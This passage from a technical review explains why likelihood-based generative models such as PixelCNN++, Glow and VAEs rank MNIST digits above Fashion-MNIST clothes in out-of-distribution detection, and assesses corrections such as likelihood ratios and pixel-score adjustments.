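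*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* offers another explanation for the poor results on 1, 4, 7 and 9: a model may be able to assemble these shapes from parts of other digits. The failure on 1s probably needs both explanations, with familiar parts reducing the bits per stroke pixel and the large background reducing the number of stroke pixels. In the counts from *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, the emptiest digit, almost certainly the 1, is 90% background, which leaves about 78 stroke pixels. If those pixels were wholly unfamiliar and took 8 bits each, a held-out 1 would take about 695 bits, slightly more than the 663 bits of an average digit in the earlier example. If they were as predictable as the strokes of other digits, at 4 bits each, it would take only 383 bits.

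The ordinary autoencoder also fails on 1s, although it does not estimate a density. *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) found the same weakness and attributed it to the digit's single stroke, which is easy to reconstruct even after training on few examples.

A detector could get a high AUROC on held-out 1s just by flagging images with unusually little ink, so a high score there doesn't show that it responds to shape. Digits with a typical amount of ink are a better test because counting ink pixels can't distinguish them from the other digits. The normalized autoencoder's AUROC of 0.949 on held-out 3s is therefore better evidence that it responds to shape than its 0.919 on held-out 1s.

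## Do normalizing flows and variational autoencoders behave in the same way?

Flows and VAEs also give digits higher likelihoods than clothes, but unlike PixelCNN++, they don't add up one prediction per pixel, so the same explanation may not apply. Flows are still similar to PixelCNN++, because their layers also predict pixels from neighboring pixels. In many VAEs, a large part of the effect comes instead from the formula that scores each rebuilt pixel, which favors black and white over gray even when the VAE rebuilds the image perfectly.

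### A pixel that is always black

A flow's log-likelihood is log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where z = f(x). The second term, called the volume term, grows as f stretches the space around x, so stretching raises the density there as long as z stays in a region where p(z) is high.

A pixel that never changes allows unlimited stretching. Take a flow for a single pixel, f(x) = a·x, with a standard Gaussian for z. The density of the pixel is then

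p(x) = (a/√(2π)) · exp(−a²x²/2)

If the pixel is black in every training image, x is always 0 and the density is about 0.4a. Each doubling of a adds one bit to the log-likelihood, and a can grow without limit.

Such a pixel gives the same bonus to every image in which it is black, whatever else the image shows, and a density near zero to any image in which it is brighter. By itself, it would therefore not favor digits over clothes. Digits gain their advantage from pixels that are black in digits but often part of the garment in pictures of clothes.

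*Closing the Dequantization Gap* (2020) explains that the usual remedy, adding uniform noise one gray level wide, stops this unlimited growth. A black pixel then takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log p over that interval cannot exceed the logarithm of the total probability in the interval, which is at most log 1 = 0. The average negative log-likelihood is therefore at least zero bits, and a flow reaches zero only if its density equals 1 throughout the interval.

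Real flows need somewhat more than zero bits for a black pixel. *MaCow* (2019) points out that uniform noise requires a density that is flat over small cubes, which smooth models find hard to produce. For example, the one-pixel flow can only produce Gaussians, even with a shift added, and the best Gaussian for the noisy black pixel needs ½ log₂(2πe/12) ≈ 0.25 bits. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on clothes needed not much more, at 0.339 bits per pixel for an all-black image.

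*Flow++* (2019) replaces the uniform noise with noise whose distribution the model learns, so that the noisy images are easier to fit. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) describes both uniform and learned noise for a newer continuous density model, which turns random noise into images by solving a differential equation.

With noise added, a flow encodes black pixels in few bits, but the number has a lower limit, much as it does for PixelCNN++. Glow's averages allow a rough comparison between the two models. If every background pixel takes 0.339 bits, the 634 background pixels of an average digit account for about 215 of its 1,437 bits, leaving 8.1 bits for each of the 150 stroke pixels. If half of a garment image is background, the same calculation gives 5.6 bits per foreground pixel. The estimates for PixelCNN++ were 8.1 and 5.7 bits.

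### Lower variance, higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the source of the high scores in the two terms of the flow's formula, using a Glow trained on the color photographs of CIFAR-10. The first term, log p(z), was slightly lower for the house numbers of SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope. But the volume term was so much higher for SVHN that its total score exceeded CIFAR-10's.

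That made the volume term seem the likely cause, so they trained a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image. The layers of this constant-volume Glow can shift pixel values by amounts that depend on the image, but any stretching must be the same for every image. The house numbers still had the higher likelihood. The reversal can therefore happen without a variable volume term, though one may contribute to it in ordinary Glow.

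The constant-volume model is also simple enough to analyze. Let p\* be the distribution of the training images and q that of the outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p(x) by a second-order expansion around a point x₀ and compared its averages over the two sets:

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ(E_q[x] − E_p\*[x]) + ½ Tr{∇²log p(x₀)(Σ_q − Σ_p\*)}

Here Σ_q and Σ_p\* are the covariance matrices of the pixels. If both sets have the same average image, the first term vanishes. For a constant-volume Glow with a Gaussian of variance σ² for z, the rest simplifies to

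−(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² Σ_pixels (var_q − var_p\*)

The factor α_c depends on the model's weights for color channel c, but it is squared, so it cannot change the sign. The outliers therefore get the higher likelihood if their pixels vary less than the training images' pixels in every channel, whatever weights the model has learned.

The house numbers in SVHN meet this condition, with variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three color channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller spread. When they reduced the variance of both datasets by moving the pixel values closer to middle gray, the likelihoods rose as predicted.

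A simple model shows why closeness to the mean pays. Suppose that a Gaussian with the mean and variance v of the training data describes each pixel separately. A set of images with the same mean and variance w then has an average log-density per pixel of

−½ log(2πv) − w/(2v)

For the training images w = v, so the last term lowers their log-likelihood by 0.5 nats per pixel (a nat is the natural-log unit, about 1.44 bits). For outliers with a quarter of the variance, the reduction is only 0.125 nats per pixel. Over 784 pixels, the outliers' log-likelihood is therefore 294 nats higher, even though the model fits the training data as well as a Gaussian can.

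Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) note in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that most pixels in MNIST have low variance, which is consistent with the high likelihood of digits. But the analysis fits digits less well than house numbers because it assumes equal means. Nalisnick and colleagues checked this assumption for SVHN and CIFAR-10, whose average images differ by less than 38 gray levels at any point. The average images of digits and clothes should differ more, because a pixel near the middle of the frame is usually part of the garment in a clothing image but is often black in a digit image.

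In the simple model, a difference d between the means raises the loss per pixel to (w + d²)/(2v). If a pixel in pictures of clothes averages 100 with a standard deviation of 80, a pixel that is always black has a loss of 10,000/12,800 ≈ 0.78 nats, compared with 0.5 for the clothes. Being black would therefore lower the digit's likelihood. The derivation also ignores correlations between pixels, which make a black area easy to predict. Low variance alone does not fully explain the results for digits.

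Kamoi and Kobayashi also questioned the analysis's assumption that the training images form a single cluster. Clothes come in distinct kinds, and an image near the average of trousers and sneakers may resemble neither. They trained models on only these two classes and replaced the usual Gaussian for z with a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, one for each class. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods of MNIST digits; higher values mean less probable images.

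| Distribution of z | Training images | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | Trousers and sneakers | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| One Gaussian | Trousers only | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| One Gaussian | Sneakers only | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Two Gaussians | Trousers and sneakers | 2,822 | 2,680 |

With two Gaussians, both models ranked digits below clothes. Training on a single class with one Gaussian helped much less, so the improvement came mainly from separating the classes in latent space. The method is hard to extend to varied data because it needs a cluster for each kind of image. With four classes of clothes, the mixture reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

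### Coupling layers predict pixels from their neighbors

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined what the layers of a flow learn. Glow and an older flow, RealNVP, consist mostly of coupling layers. Each coupling layer hides part of its input behind a mask, and a neural network computes a shift t and a log-scale s from the visible part. The layer then changes the masked values:

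y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The volume term for this layer is the sum of the values of s, so training favors large values. But a large s also magnifies x + t, and p(z) falls if the result is far from zero. A large s therefore increases the likelihood only where −t is close to the masked value, so the network has to predict the masked pixels from the visible ones.

PixelCNN++ performs nearly the same task. If a coupling layer passes its output directly to a standard Gaussian, the masked pixel follows a Gaussian centered at −t with standard deviation exp(−s). The shift corresponds to the location in PixelCNN++, and exp(−s) corresponds to the scale.

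The standard mask is a checkerboard, so every masked pixel has visible neighbors. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two coupling layers on Fashion-MNIST and displayed the outputs of its networks, which predicted the masked pixels well for both clothes and digits. The values of s were especially large in the background and in other uniform patches, where the network could predict that a pixel surrounded by black was black too. Other masks in RealNVP and Glow hide whole channels, but only after the flow has moved neighboring pixels into different channels, so the network still predicts pixels from their neighbors.

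This explains the volume term in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment. An image with large even areas allows large values of s, which add up to a high volume term. In a constant-volume Glow, s cannot vary with the image, so an even area can raise the likelihood only by making the prediction errors, and hence z, smaller.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that layers can also pass information to each other. They replaced the checkerboard with masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the next two layers reproduced their masked halves almost perfectly. They did so even for digits, although a network trained on clothes could not infer one half of a digit from the other. The first layer must have encoded the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer had learned to decode it, even in unfamiliar images.

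To test whether these behaviors cause the high scores, the researchers changed the model so that it could rely on them less. In one version, a mask makes information about a part of the image pass through three layers before a layer can use it to update that part. With this mask, clothes had a higher average likelihood than digits. The half-image masks improved the ranking, but digits still had a higher average likelihood.

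They also narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers to a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 values. A narrow network cannot copy its input to its output, so it cannot use neighboring pixels as easily. Clothes had a higher likelihood than digits at all three sizes, and the two overlapped less at 50 and 10 than at 100. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothes stayed the same.

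These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlations with black pixels, because the images stay the same and only the model changes. They support a cause somewhat broader than the background, since neighboring pixels also help to predict patches inside an object. The same changes worked less well on photographs. A RealNVP with a bottleneck, trained on the celebrity portraits in CelebA, still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

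Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one when explicitly trained to do so, but ordinary training provides no second dataset. Flows also did better when trained on features from an image classifier instead of pixels. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached an AUROC of 0.73 against SVHN, and flows trained on SVHN or CelebA features came close to 1 against the other datasets.

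### Why many VAEs favor black and white

A VAE rebuilds all the pixels from a short code, so no pixel's neighbors are directly available when the model predicts its value. Many VAEs for gray images score the result with the Bernoulli formula, which comes from pixels that can only be black or white. With brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel of true value x and rebuilt value x̂ scores

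x log x̂ + (1 − x) log(1 − x̂)

For a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1, this is the log-probability of the true value. Researchers often use the formula for gray pixels as well, although it is not a proper probability for them.

To find the best possible score for a pixel, set the derivative with respect to x̂ to zero:

x/x̂ − (1 − x)/(1 − x̂) = 0

A perfect reconstruction (x̂ = x) gets the highest score, as it should, but that score, x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), depends on the pixel's brightness.

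| Brightness x | Best score per pixel (nats) | Best score for a uniform 784-pixel image (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.325 | −255 |
| 0.25 | −0.562 | −441 |
| 0.5 (mid-gray) | −0.693 | −543 |
| 0.75 | −0.562 | −441 |
| 1 (white) | 0 | 0 |

A mid-gray image therefore scores 543 nats, or one bit per pixel, lower than a black one even when the VAE reconstructs both perfectly, so improving the VAE cannot remove this gap.

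The handicap is large enough to hide serious errors. A garment with 392 mid-gray foreground pixels on black scores only −272 nats, even if the VAE rebuilds it perfectly. A digit with 150 pure white stroke pixels gets the same score if the VAE rebuilds the background correctly but gives the strokes a brightness of only 0.163, a dark gray, because each stroke pixel then scores log 0.163 ≈ −1.81.

Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021) measured the effect in *Bayesian Autoencoders* by training autoencoders on Fashion-MNIST with different scoring formulas. The continuous Bernoulli formula corrects the Bernoulli to give a proper density for values between 0 and 1. The Gaussian had a fixed variance of 1, so its score is minus half the squared error plus a constant. The table shows the AUROC for telling clothes from digits.

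| Scoring formula | Ordinary autoencoder | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 0.230 | 0.393 |
| Continuous Bernoulli | 0.203 | 0.301 |
| Gaussian, fixed variance | 0.978 | 0.987 |

The best possible Gaussian score is the same for every brightness, so black pixels have no built-in advantage. The VAE rebuilt digits as clothes-like images, and the Gaussian formula penalized the resulting errors. In an ensemble of autoencoders, the share of black pixels correlated at 0.81 with the Bernoulli score and 0.87 with the continuous Bernoulli score. Yong and colleagues found no such dependence for the Gaussian score.

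Yong and colleagues conclude that the Bernoulli likelihood causes the failure on clothes and digits. This is convincing for their own models but doesn't explain the failure in general. Glow, PixelCNN++ and the VAE of Nalisnick and colleagues, which assigned a separate probability to each gray level, don't use the Bernoulli likelihood, yet all of them still ranked digits above clothes. The Gaussian likelihood's fixed variance may also matter, because it prevents the model from raising its score by predicting black pixels with more certainty. Using a Gaussian likelihood doesn't always solve the problem either, since Yong and colleagues could not get good results with CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

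### Correcting the pixel scores

The U-shaped curve that Chauhan and colleagues measured on uniform images has the same source. Their VAE used the continuous Bernoulli, and the score they calculated for a perfect reconstruction at each gray level nearly matched the measured curve. The VAE's low likelihood for gray images therefore came mostly from the continuous Bernoulli formula rather than from poor reconstruction.

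With the continuous Bernoulli, a mid-gray pixel can score at most 0, while the score of a pure black pixel has no upper limit, like the density of a constant pixel in a flow without noise. The black pixel's score grows very slowly as the shape parameter λ approaches zero, and at λ = 0.000001 it is only about 2.6 nats.

Chauhan and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the score of a perfect reconstruction, removes this bias. For the plain Bernoulli, each pixel's reconstruction score becomes

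−[x log(x/x̂) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − x̂))]

The corrected score is zero for a perfect reconstruction at any brightness and negative otherwise. In the example above, the garment's score rises from −272 to 0, while the digit's stays at −272 because its pixels are all pure black or white. The correction needs no retraining.

Chauhan and colleagues also found a U-shaped curve for a VAE trained on CelebA that gives each of the 256 gray levels its own probability. Such a VAE should not need correcting, since a perfect prediction can reach probability 1 at any level. But when a pixel was mid-gray, the VAE spread its probability over both darker and lighter levels. Near black or white, it could spread probability in only one direction, so more of it fell on the true value.

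No formula gives the size of this bias, so they estimated it from the training images. For each gray level, they averaged the probability that the VAE assigned to that level over all the training pixels that had it. They then subtracted the logarithm of this average from the score of every test pixel with that level. After this correction, a black pixel raises the score only if the VAE gives it a higher probability than the average for black training pixels.

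This kind of correction would restore the right order in the earlier worked example for a model of clothes. Background pixels usually take 0.1 bit and foreground pixels 6 bits, so subtracting these amounts gives a typical garment a corrected total of zero. A digit's background also comes to zero, but its 150 stroke pixels each take 2 bits more than usual, for a total of 300 bits. This total reflects only the unfamiliar strokes, because the correction removes the effect of the digit's larger background. The example treats all foreground pixels alike, whereas the real correction differs by gray level.

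Chauhan and colleagues also stretched the contrast of every image, using its 5th and 95th percentiles of brightness, P₅ and P₉₅:

x′ = min(max(0, (x − P₅)/(P₉₅ − P₅)), 1)

A dull gray coat on a black background brightens until its brightest pixels are white. A typical digit changes little because its pixels already range from black to nearly white.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the combination on four grayscale datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters and photographs of hand signs. They trained VAEs on each and used the other three, along with random noise, as outliers. The corrected scores beat the raw likelihoods in nearly every case. With Fashion-MNIST as the training set, the AUROC was typically at or near 1 for all the outliers. The corrected scores still did better when the code was enlarged from 20 values to as many as 100.

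The choice of preprocessing can still matter for particular outliers. When the researchers replaced contrast stretching with whitening, which equalizes the variance of the images, results on grayscale data were similar overall. But the VAE trained on clothes had an AUROC of only 0.42 against hand signs, compared with 1 against digits, letters and noise.

The correction also did poorly when the training set was CIFAR-10, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.66 for everything except noise. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to a VAE having to learn where things are in the frame in order to rebuild an image. VAEs trained on other photographs gave lower corrected likelihoods to images like those they were trained on after the researchers shifted, flipped or rotated them. This sensitivity to position and orientation makes VAEs better suited to datasets like MNIST, in which the objects are centered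 and upright, than to the varied scenes of CIFAR-10.

### How much each model depends on neighboring pixels

Umapathi and colleagues compared the three kinds of model. For each pixel of a CIFAR-10 test image, they replaced the 3×3 patch around it with random values and measured how far the log-likelihood fell, as a percentage of its original value. It fell most for PixelCNN++, less for Glow and least for the VAE.

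This order fits how the models work. A VAE's code describes the whole image, so noise in one small patch affects its predictions less than it affects those of the other two models, which rely on nearby pixels. The models also benefited in the same order from Umapathi and colleagues' correction, which rearranges images to cancel the effect of local patterns.

The percentages are a crude measure, however. Converting pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 adds a constant to the log-density of a continuous model such as Glow, so the drop caused by the noise stays the same in nats but changes as a percentage. Umapathi and colleagues compared the models only on color photographs. Neighboring pixels could matter more to all three models on Fashion-MNIST, because so much of each image is plain black.

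## Does comparing with a background model correct the score?

A black background raises an image's score whether or not the object in front of it is familiar. One remedy is to train a second density model that captures the background but little about clothes, then subtract its log-likelihood from the main model's. Ren and colleagues proposed this method, and their PixelCNN++ ranked clothes above digits in almost every pair when they used it. Others have had less success repeating the result, and the researchers' tuning data show that the method can fail badly on other outliers.

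### Deriving the ratio

Ren and colleagues suppose that every pixel has a hidden label, B for background or S for semantic, which is their word for foreground. Let x_B be the background pixels of an image and x_S its foreground pixels. If the two parts arise independently, the probability of the image is a product:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

Only p(x_S) depends on what the object looks like, but nobody knows the labels, so it can't be computed directly. The method instead uses two models of the whole image: the main model p_θ, trained on clothes, and the background model p_θ₀. The logarithm of their ratio is

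LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

= [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ₀(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)]

The ratio is useful if two assumptions hold. It assumes that both models fit the background equally well, so the first bracket is about zero. It also assumes that the main model has a sharper distribution over the foreground, because it trained on intact garments. The second bracket should then be large for clothes and small for digits, which neither model has learned much about, so a low ratio marks an outlier.

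A conference reviewer of the paper by Ren and colleagues doubted that background and foreground are independent, since darkening an image, for instance, would affect both. This matters little for PixelCNN++, which doesn't need that assumption. The reviewer also asked how the method identifies the foreground pixels of a test image. It doesn't, because the score is the difference over all 784 pixels, and the method relies on the background terms to cancel.

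The ratio also resembles the optimal test behind Bishop's rule, with a learned density in place of Bishop's constant p_out. It would be optimal if the outliers came from the background model's distribution, but digits don't, so the method needs experimental support.

### Training on corrupted images

Ren and colleagues train the background model on damaged copies of the clothes, a procedure they took from genetic mutation, since they first developed the method for bacterial DNA. The full algorithm has five steps:

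1. Train a PixelCNN++ on the original clothes.
2. Copy the training images. Replace each pixel, with probability μ, by a random value drawn evenly from 0 to 255.
3. Train a second PixelCNN++ with the same architecture on the damaged copies. Optionally, add a penalty with coefficient λ on the squares of the network's weights, known as L2 regularization.
4. Score each test image, undamaged, under both models and subtract.
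5. Flag the image if the difference is below a threshold.

At μ = 0.3, the second step replaces about 235 of an image's 784 pixels. Enough black remains for the network to learn that the area around a garment is usually black, but outlines and folds become harder to learn. The weight penalty also discourages the network from fitting fine detail. Training and scoring take about twice as long as with a single model.

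### Results on clothes and digits

The table shows AUROCs averaged over ten runs, with clothes as the training set and digits as the outliers. The last two rows show comparison methods that use classifiers instead of density models.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.089 | 0.002 |
| Likelihood ratio, tuning μ only | 0.973 | 0.031 |
| Likelihood ratio, tuning μ and λ | 0.994 | 0.001 |
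| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.017 |
| Classifier separating clothes from corrupted clothes | 0.455 | 0.105 |

Ren and colleagues label the spreads as standard errors, but some of them are probably standard deviations. No AUROC can exceed 1, so ten values that average 0.973 cannot have a standard error above about 0.027. Either way, the results varied noticeably between runs without the weight penalty and hardly at all with it.

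The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a clothing classifier's internal features for an image lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features. It was the best of the other methods, but unlike the ratio, it needs class labels. Under the spreads assumed earlier, counting black pixels could plausibly reach an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.975 on this pair of datasets. The ratio's 0.973 falls within that range, so it is not strong evidence that the ratio responds to the shape of the object, though its 0.994 is above the range.

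The poor result in the last row is surprising because, in theory, that classifier estimates the same quantity as the ratio. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of clothes and corrupted clothes, its ideal log-odds for an image x are exactly log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p and p₀ are the true densities of the two sets. In practice, it ranked clothes above digits less often than guessing would. The comparison isn't exact, since the classifier's corruption rate was at most 0.1. Ren and colleagues suggest that the features it learned were good for spotting corruption but did not carry over to digits. Digits resemble neither training set, so the training data do not determine the ratio there, and the ratio method's success depends on how two PixelCNN++ networks happen to generalize.

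Maps of the ratio at each pixel fit the intended explanation, because the foreground now stood out instead of the background. The garments with the highest ratios were typical shirts and bags that contrasted strongly with the background. Those with the lowest ratios had rare patterns, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes, so a threshold would wrongly flag these garments first.

### How much of the background cancels?

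The first assumption, that both models fit the background equally well, cannot hold exactly when one of them trains on corrupted images. Take a pixel that is certain to be black in the original. After corruption with μ = 0.3, it is still black with probability 0.7, and the random replacement is black with probability 1/256. A background model that fits the corrupted images perfectly therefore gives black a probability of at most

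0.7 + 0.3/256 ≈ 0.70

or about 0.51 bits. Black neighbors can't improve on this, because the corruption affects each pixel independently. The minimum is 0.15 bits at μ = 0.1 and 0.32 bits at μ = 0.2. The main model can encode the same pixel in almost no bits, so up to half a bit per background pixel does not cancel. The remainder is positive, which means that it still favors emptier images.

The worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the background model predicts the original value of a pixel as well as the main model does, and differs only in allowing for corruption. If the main model gives the true value a probability p, the background model then gives it 0.7p + 0.3/256. A black pixel rises from 0.1 to 0.61 bits and a fabric pixel from 6 to 6.37 bits. A stroke pixel stays at 8 bits, because a blind guess is no worse when some pixels are random. These differences add up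 to the ratio:

| Image | From background pixels (bits) | From foreground pixels (bits) | Log-likelihood ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment | 392 × 0.51 = 200 | 392 × 0.37 = 145 | 345 |
| Digit | 634 × 0.51 = 323 | 150 × 0 = 0 | 323 |

Subtraction removes most of the distortion even though the first assumption fails. The digit's extra background lowers its code length by about 1,428 bits under the main model alone, but raises its ratio by only 34 bits.

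However, the garment is ahead by only 22 bits, which is too little for reliable detection if images of the same kind vary by much more than that. A wider margin has to come from relaxing the second assumption. Corrupted neighbors predict fabric poorly, so a real background model should need more than 6.37 bits for a fabric pixel. Each extra bit per fabric pixel would raise the garment's ratio by 392 bits. The digit would gain little, because the main model in the example already predicts strokes no better than chance.

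A fitted background model may also behave quite differently from the ideal one, because it trains on corrupted images but scores clean ones. Unbroken patches of black are rare in its training data. At μ = 0.3, only 1.4% of groups of 12 neighboring pixels contain no corrupted pixel. The network has to extrapolate to such patches and may give black a probability well above 0.70.

In Ren and colleagues' results, the digits' ratios clustered around zero, not around the 323 bits of the example, while the clothes' ratios were mostly positive. The background may cancel better than it would with an ideal model. Alternatively, the main model may predict strokes much worse than the background model does, because its narrow curves miss the true values, and this loss may offset the background's remaining contribution. Summing the ratio separately over background and foreground pixels would distinguish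 the two explanations.

### A defense based on entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, defend likelihood ratios on more general grounds, without dividing the image into background and foreground. Let Q be the distribution of the incoming images. Their average log-likelihood under the main model P_θ is

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H[Q]

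For whole-number pixel values, the entropy H[Q] is the average number of bits that the best possible code for images from Q would need. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P_θ) is the average number of extra bits needed when the code is built for P_θ instead. Digits probably have much lower entropy than clothes, so a model of clothes can give digits the higher average likelihood even though it models them poorly.

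Subtracting the log-likelihood under a comparison model R gives

E_Q[log p_θ(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ)

The entropy term cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that this might explain why ratios work, whether R is a background model, a model of unrelated images or a file compressor. Their argument is about averages, so it may not hold for a single image, and they did not test it experimentally.

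The cancellation cannot be the whole explanation, because KL(Q‖R) also depends on the entropy of Q. Bishop's method, the earliest ratio approach known to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, implies an R that gives every possible image the same probability. The entropy term cancels here too, but the ratio is only the raw log-likelihood plus a constant, so digits still rank above clothes.

The argument therefore also requires that the main model fit the training distribution P well and that KL(Q‖R) not be much larger than KL(P‖R). The second condition means that the comparison model should fit the outliers about as well as it fits the training images, or better.

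We can check the second condition with the worked example. If we assume that the entropies of digits and clothes equal their code lengths under the models trained on each, 663 and 2,391 bits, then the main model is perfect for clothes and uses 600 extra bits for a digit.

| Comparison model | Extra bits for digits, KL(Q‖R) | Extra bits for clothes, KL(P‖R) | Average ratio, digits | Average ratio, clothes |
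|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all images | 5,609 | 3,881 | 5,009 | 3,881 |
| Ideal background model, μ = 0.3 | 923 | 345 | 323 | 345 |

Both comparison models fit digits worse than clothes, so neither meets the condition, but the condition is stricter than necessary. Clothes get the higher ratio whenever the difference between the first two columns is less than the 600 extra bits that digits need under the main model. That difference is 1,728 bits for the uniform model and 578 for the background model, so only the background model gives clothes the higher ratio. On this account, it helps because it fits digits and clothes more evenly than the uniform model.

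### Choosing the corruption rate and the weight penalty

The user must choose μ and λ, and the choice greatly affects the result. Ren and colleagues tried three values of each. To avoid tuning on the digits, they chose the settings that best separated clothes from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. They also tested tuning without real outliers, using images of clothes with 2% of their pixels replaced at random. The table gives the AUROCs from one run.

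| μ | λ | Outliers: NotMNIST letters | Outliers: clothes with 2% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.984 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.433 | 0.989 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.414 | 0.989 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.426 | 0.971 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.432 | 0.977 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.777 | 0.851 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.856 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.489 | 0.971 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.798 | 0.857 |

Against letters, six of the nine settings did worse than guessing. The best, μ = 0.3 with λ = 100, reached only 0.798, although the same run reached 0.996 on digits. These were the highest values of μ and λ that the researchers tried, so the best setting may lie outside the range they tested.

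The three settings that worked best on letters were the three worst on corrupted clothes. Ren and colleagues tuned on corrupted clothes and chose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 on digits. They took this as a sign that μ and λ are easy to tune. In the table, however, the same setting has an AUROC of 0.414 on letters, which is worse than guessing.

A second reviewer of Ren and colleagues' paper also disagreed with their conclusion, because the weight penalty seemed to affect the two kinds of outlier differently. The penalty brought a small gain at best, so the reviewer asked whether it would be better to leave it out when no real outliers are available.

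The scale of the pixel values matters too. The main results come from networks given values from 0 to 255. When Ren and colleagues rescaled the values to between −1 and 1, the AUROC fell to 0.936, slightly below that of the Mahalanobis distance. They suggest that the original scale led to a better background model because it changed how the network was initialized. But they also trained the rescaled version for 600,000 steps instead of 50,000, so the longer training may be partly responsible.

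### Attempts to repeat the result

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to compare their detector with the ratio on images of clothes and digits, but could not reproduce the published results with the code Ren and colleagues had released. They printed the original figures for completeness and said they could draw no conclusions about the validity of those figures. They don't report the AUROC they got or what went wrong, so it is hard to judge whether the problem lay in the method, the code or the settings.

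Umapathi and colleagues' own implementation of the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.75 on this pair, far below the original result but far above the raw likelihood of Ren and colleagues' model. Their score based on rotated and mirrored copies did about 48% better than the ratio on average across all their grayscale comparisons. They conclude that the ratio's success is "architecture dependent", and in the published version they describe their PixelCNN++ as simpler than Ren and colleagues' model.

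Umapathi and colleagues changed more than the architecture. They used μ = 0.1 for grayscale images and 0.3 for color photographs, citing the original study's recommendation, but the best values in that study were usually the reverse, 0.3 for clothes and 0.1 for color photographs. They also mention no weight penalty, and in the tuning table above, μ = 0.1 without a penalty was the worst setting against letters. Their networks used five logistic curves per pixel instead of one, and they enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels. Their result shows that the method is fragile, but not which of these changes caused the drop.

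Alibi Detect's *Likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection with PixelCNN++*, a worked example from an open-source library, follows the original more closely and did better. Its network matches the original in layers, filters and curves per pixel, and it uses μ = 0.2 with no weight penalty. It correctly classified 90.1% of a test set of 10,000 garments and 10,000 digits, missing about 1,080 digits and wrongly flagging about 890 garments.

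The example doesn't report an AUROC, but we can estimate one roughly from its accuracy. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 90.1% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, close to the 0.973 that Ren and colleagues reported without the weight penalty. By the same conversion, their 0.994 with the penalty would correspond to an accuracy of about 96%. The example therefore supports their first result but doesn't test the second.

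It also shows that the threshold is hard to set in practice. Alibi Detect set it using 500 images, half of them digits, with the share of outliers specified as 50%. The resulting threshold was a ratio of about 97 nats, or 139 bits, so many images with a positive ratio still counted as outliers. Zero is therefore not a natural dividing line, and a user who doesn't know what share of the incoming images are outliers can't set the threshold this way. They could instead set it from clothes alone, by accepting a fixed percentage of them.

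Seldon still documents the method in its Alibi Detect library, and *Source code for alibi_detect.od.llr* sets the corruption rate to 0.2 by default. The DataEval toolkit has the same default. In the tuning table, that rate without a weight penalty gave an AUROC of only 0.426 against letters, so the default is risky for outliers other than digits.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty in neural networks, still presents the ratio as a more effective score than the raw density. But it notes that the ratio does not fully solve the problem, because the user must first discover the background statistics and train a model for them. Some newer detectors use no comparison model. The one in *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests the noise that a flow produces from each image.

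## Can a file compressor do the correcting?

Like a density model, a file compressor needs few bits for an empty background, but it needs no training. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used a compressor in place of a trained background model, subtracting the size of each image's compressed file from the image's negative log-likelihood. With a Glow model trained on images of clothes, the resulting score separated digits from clothes almost perfectly with one compressor but did no better than guessing with another.

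### Likelihood rises as noise gets simpler

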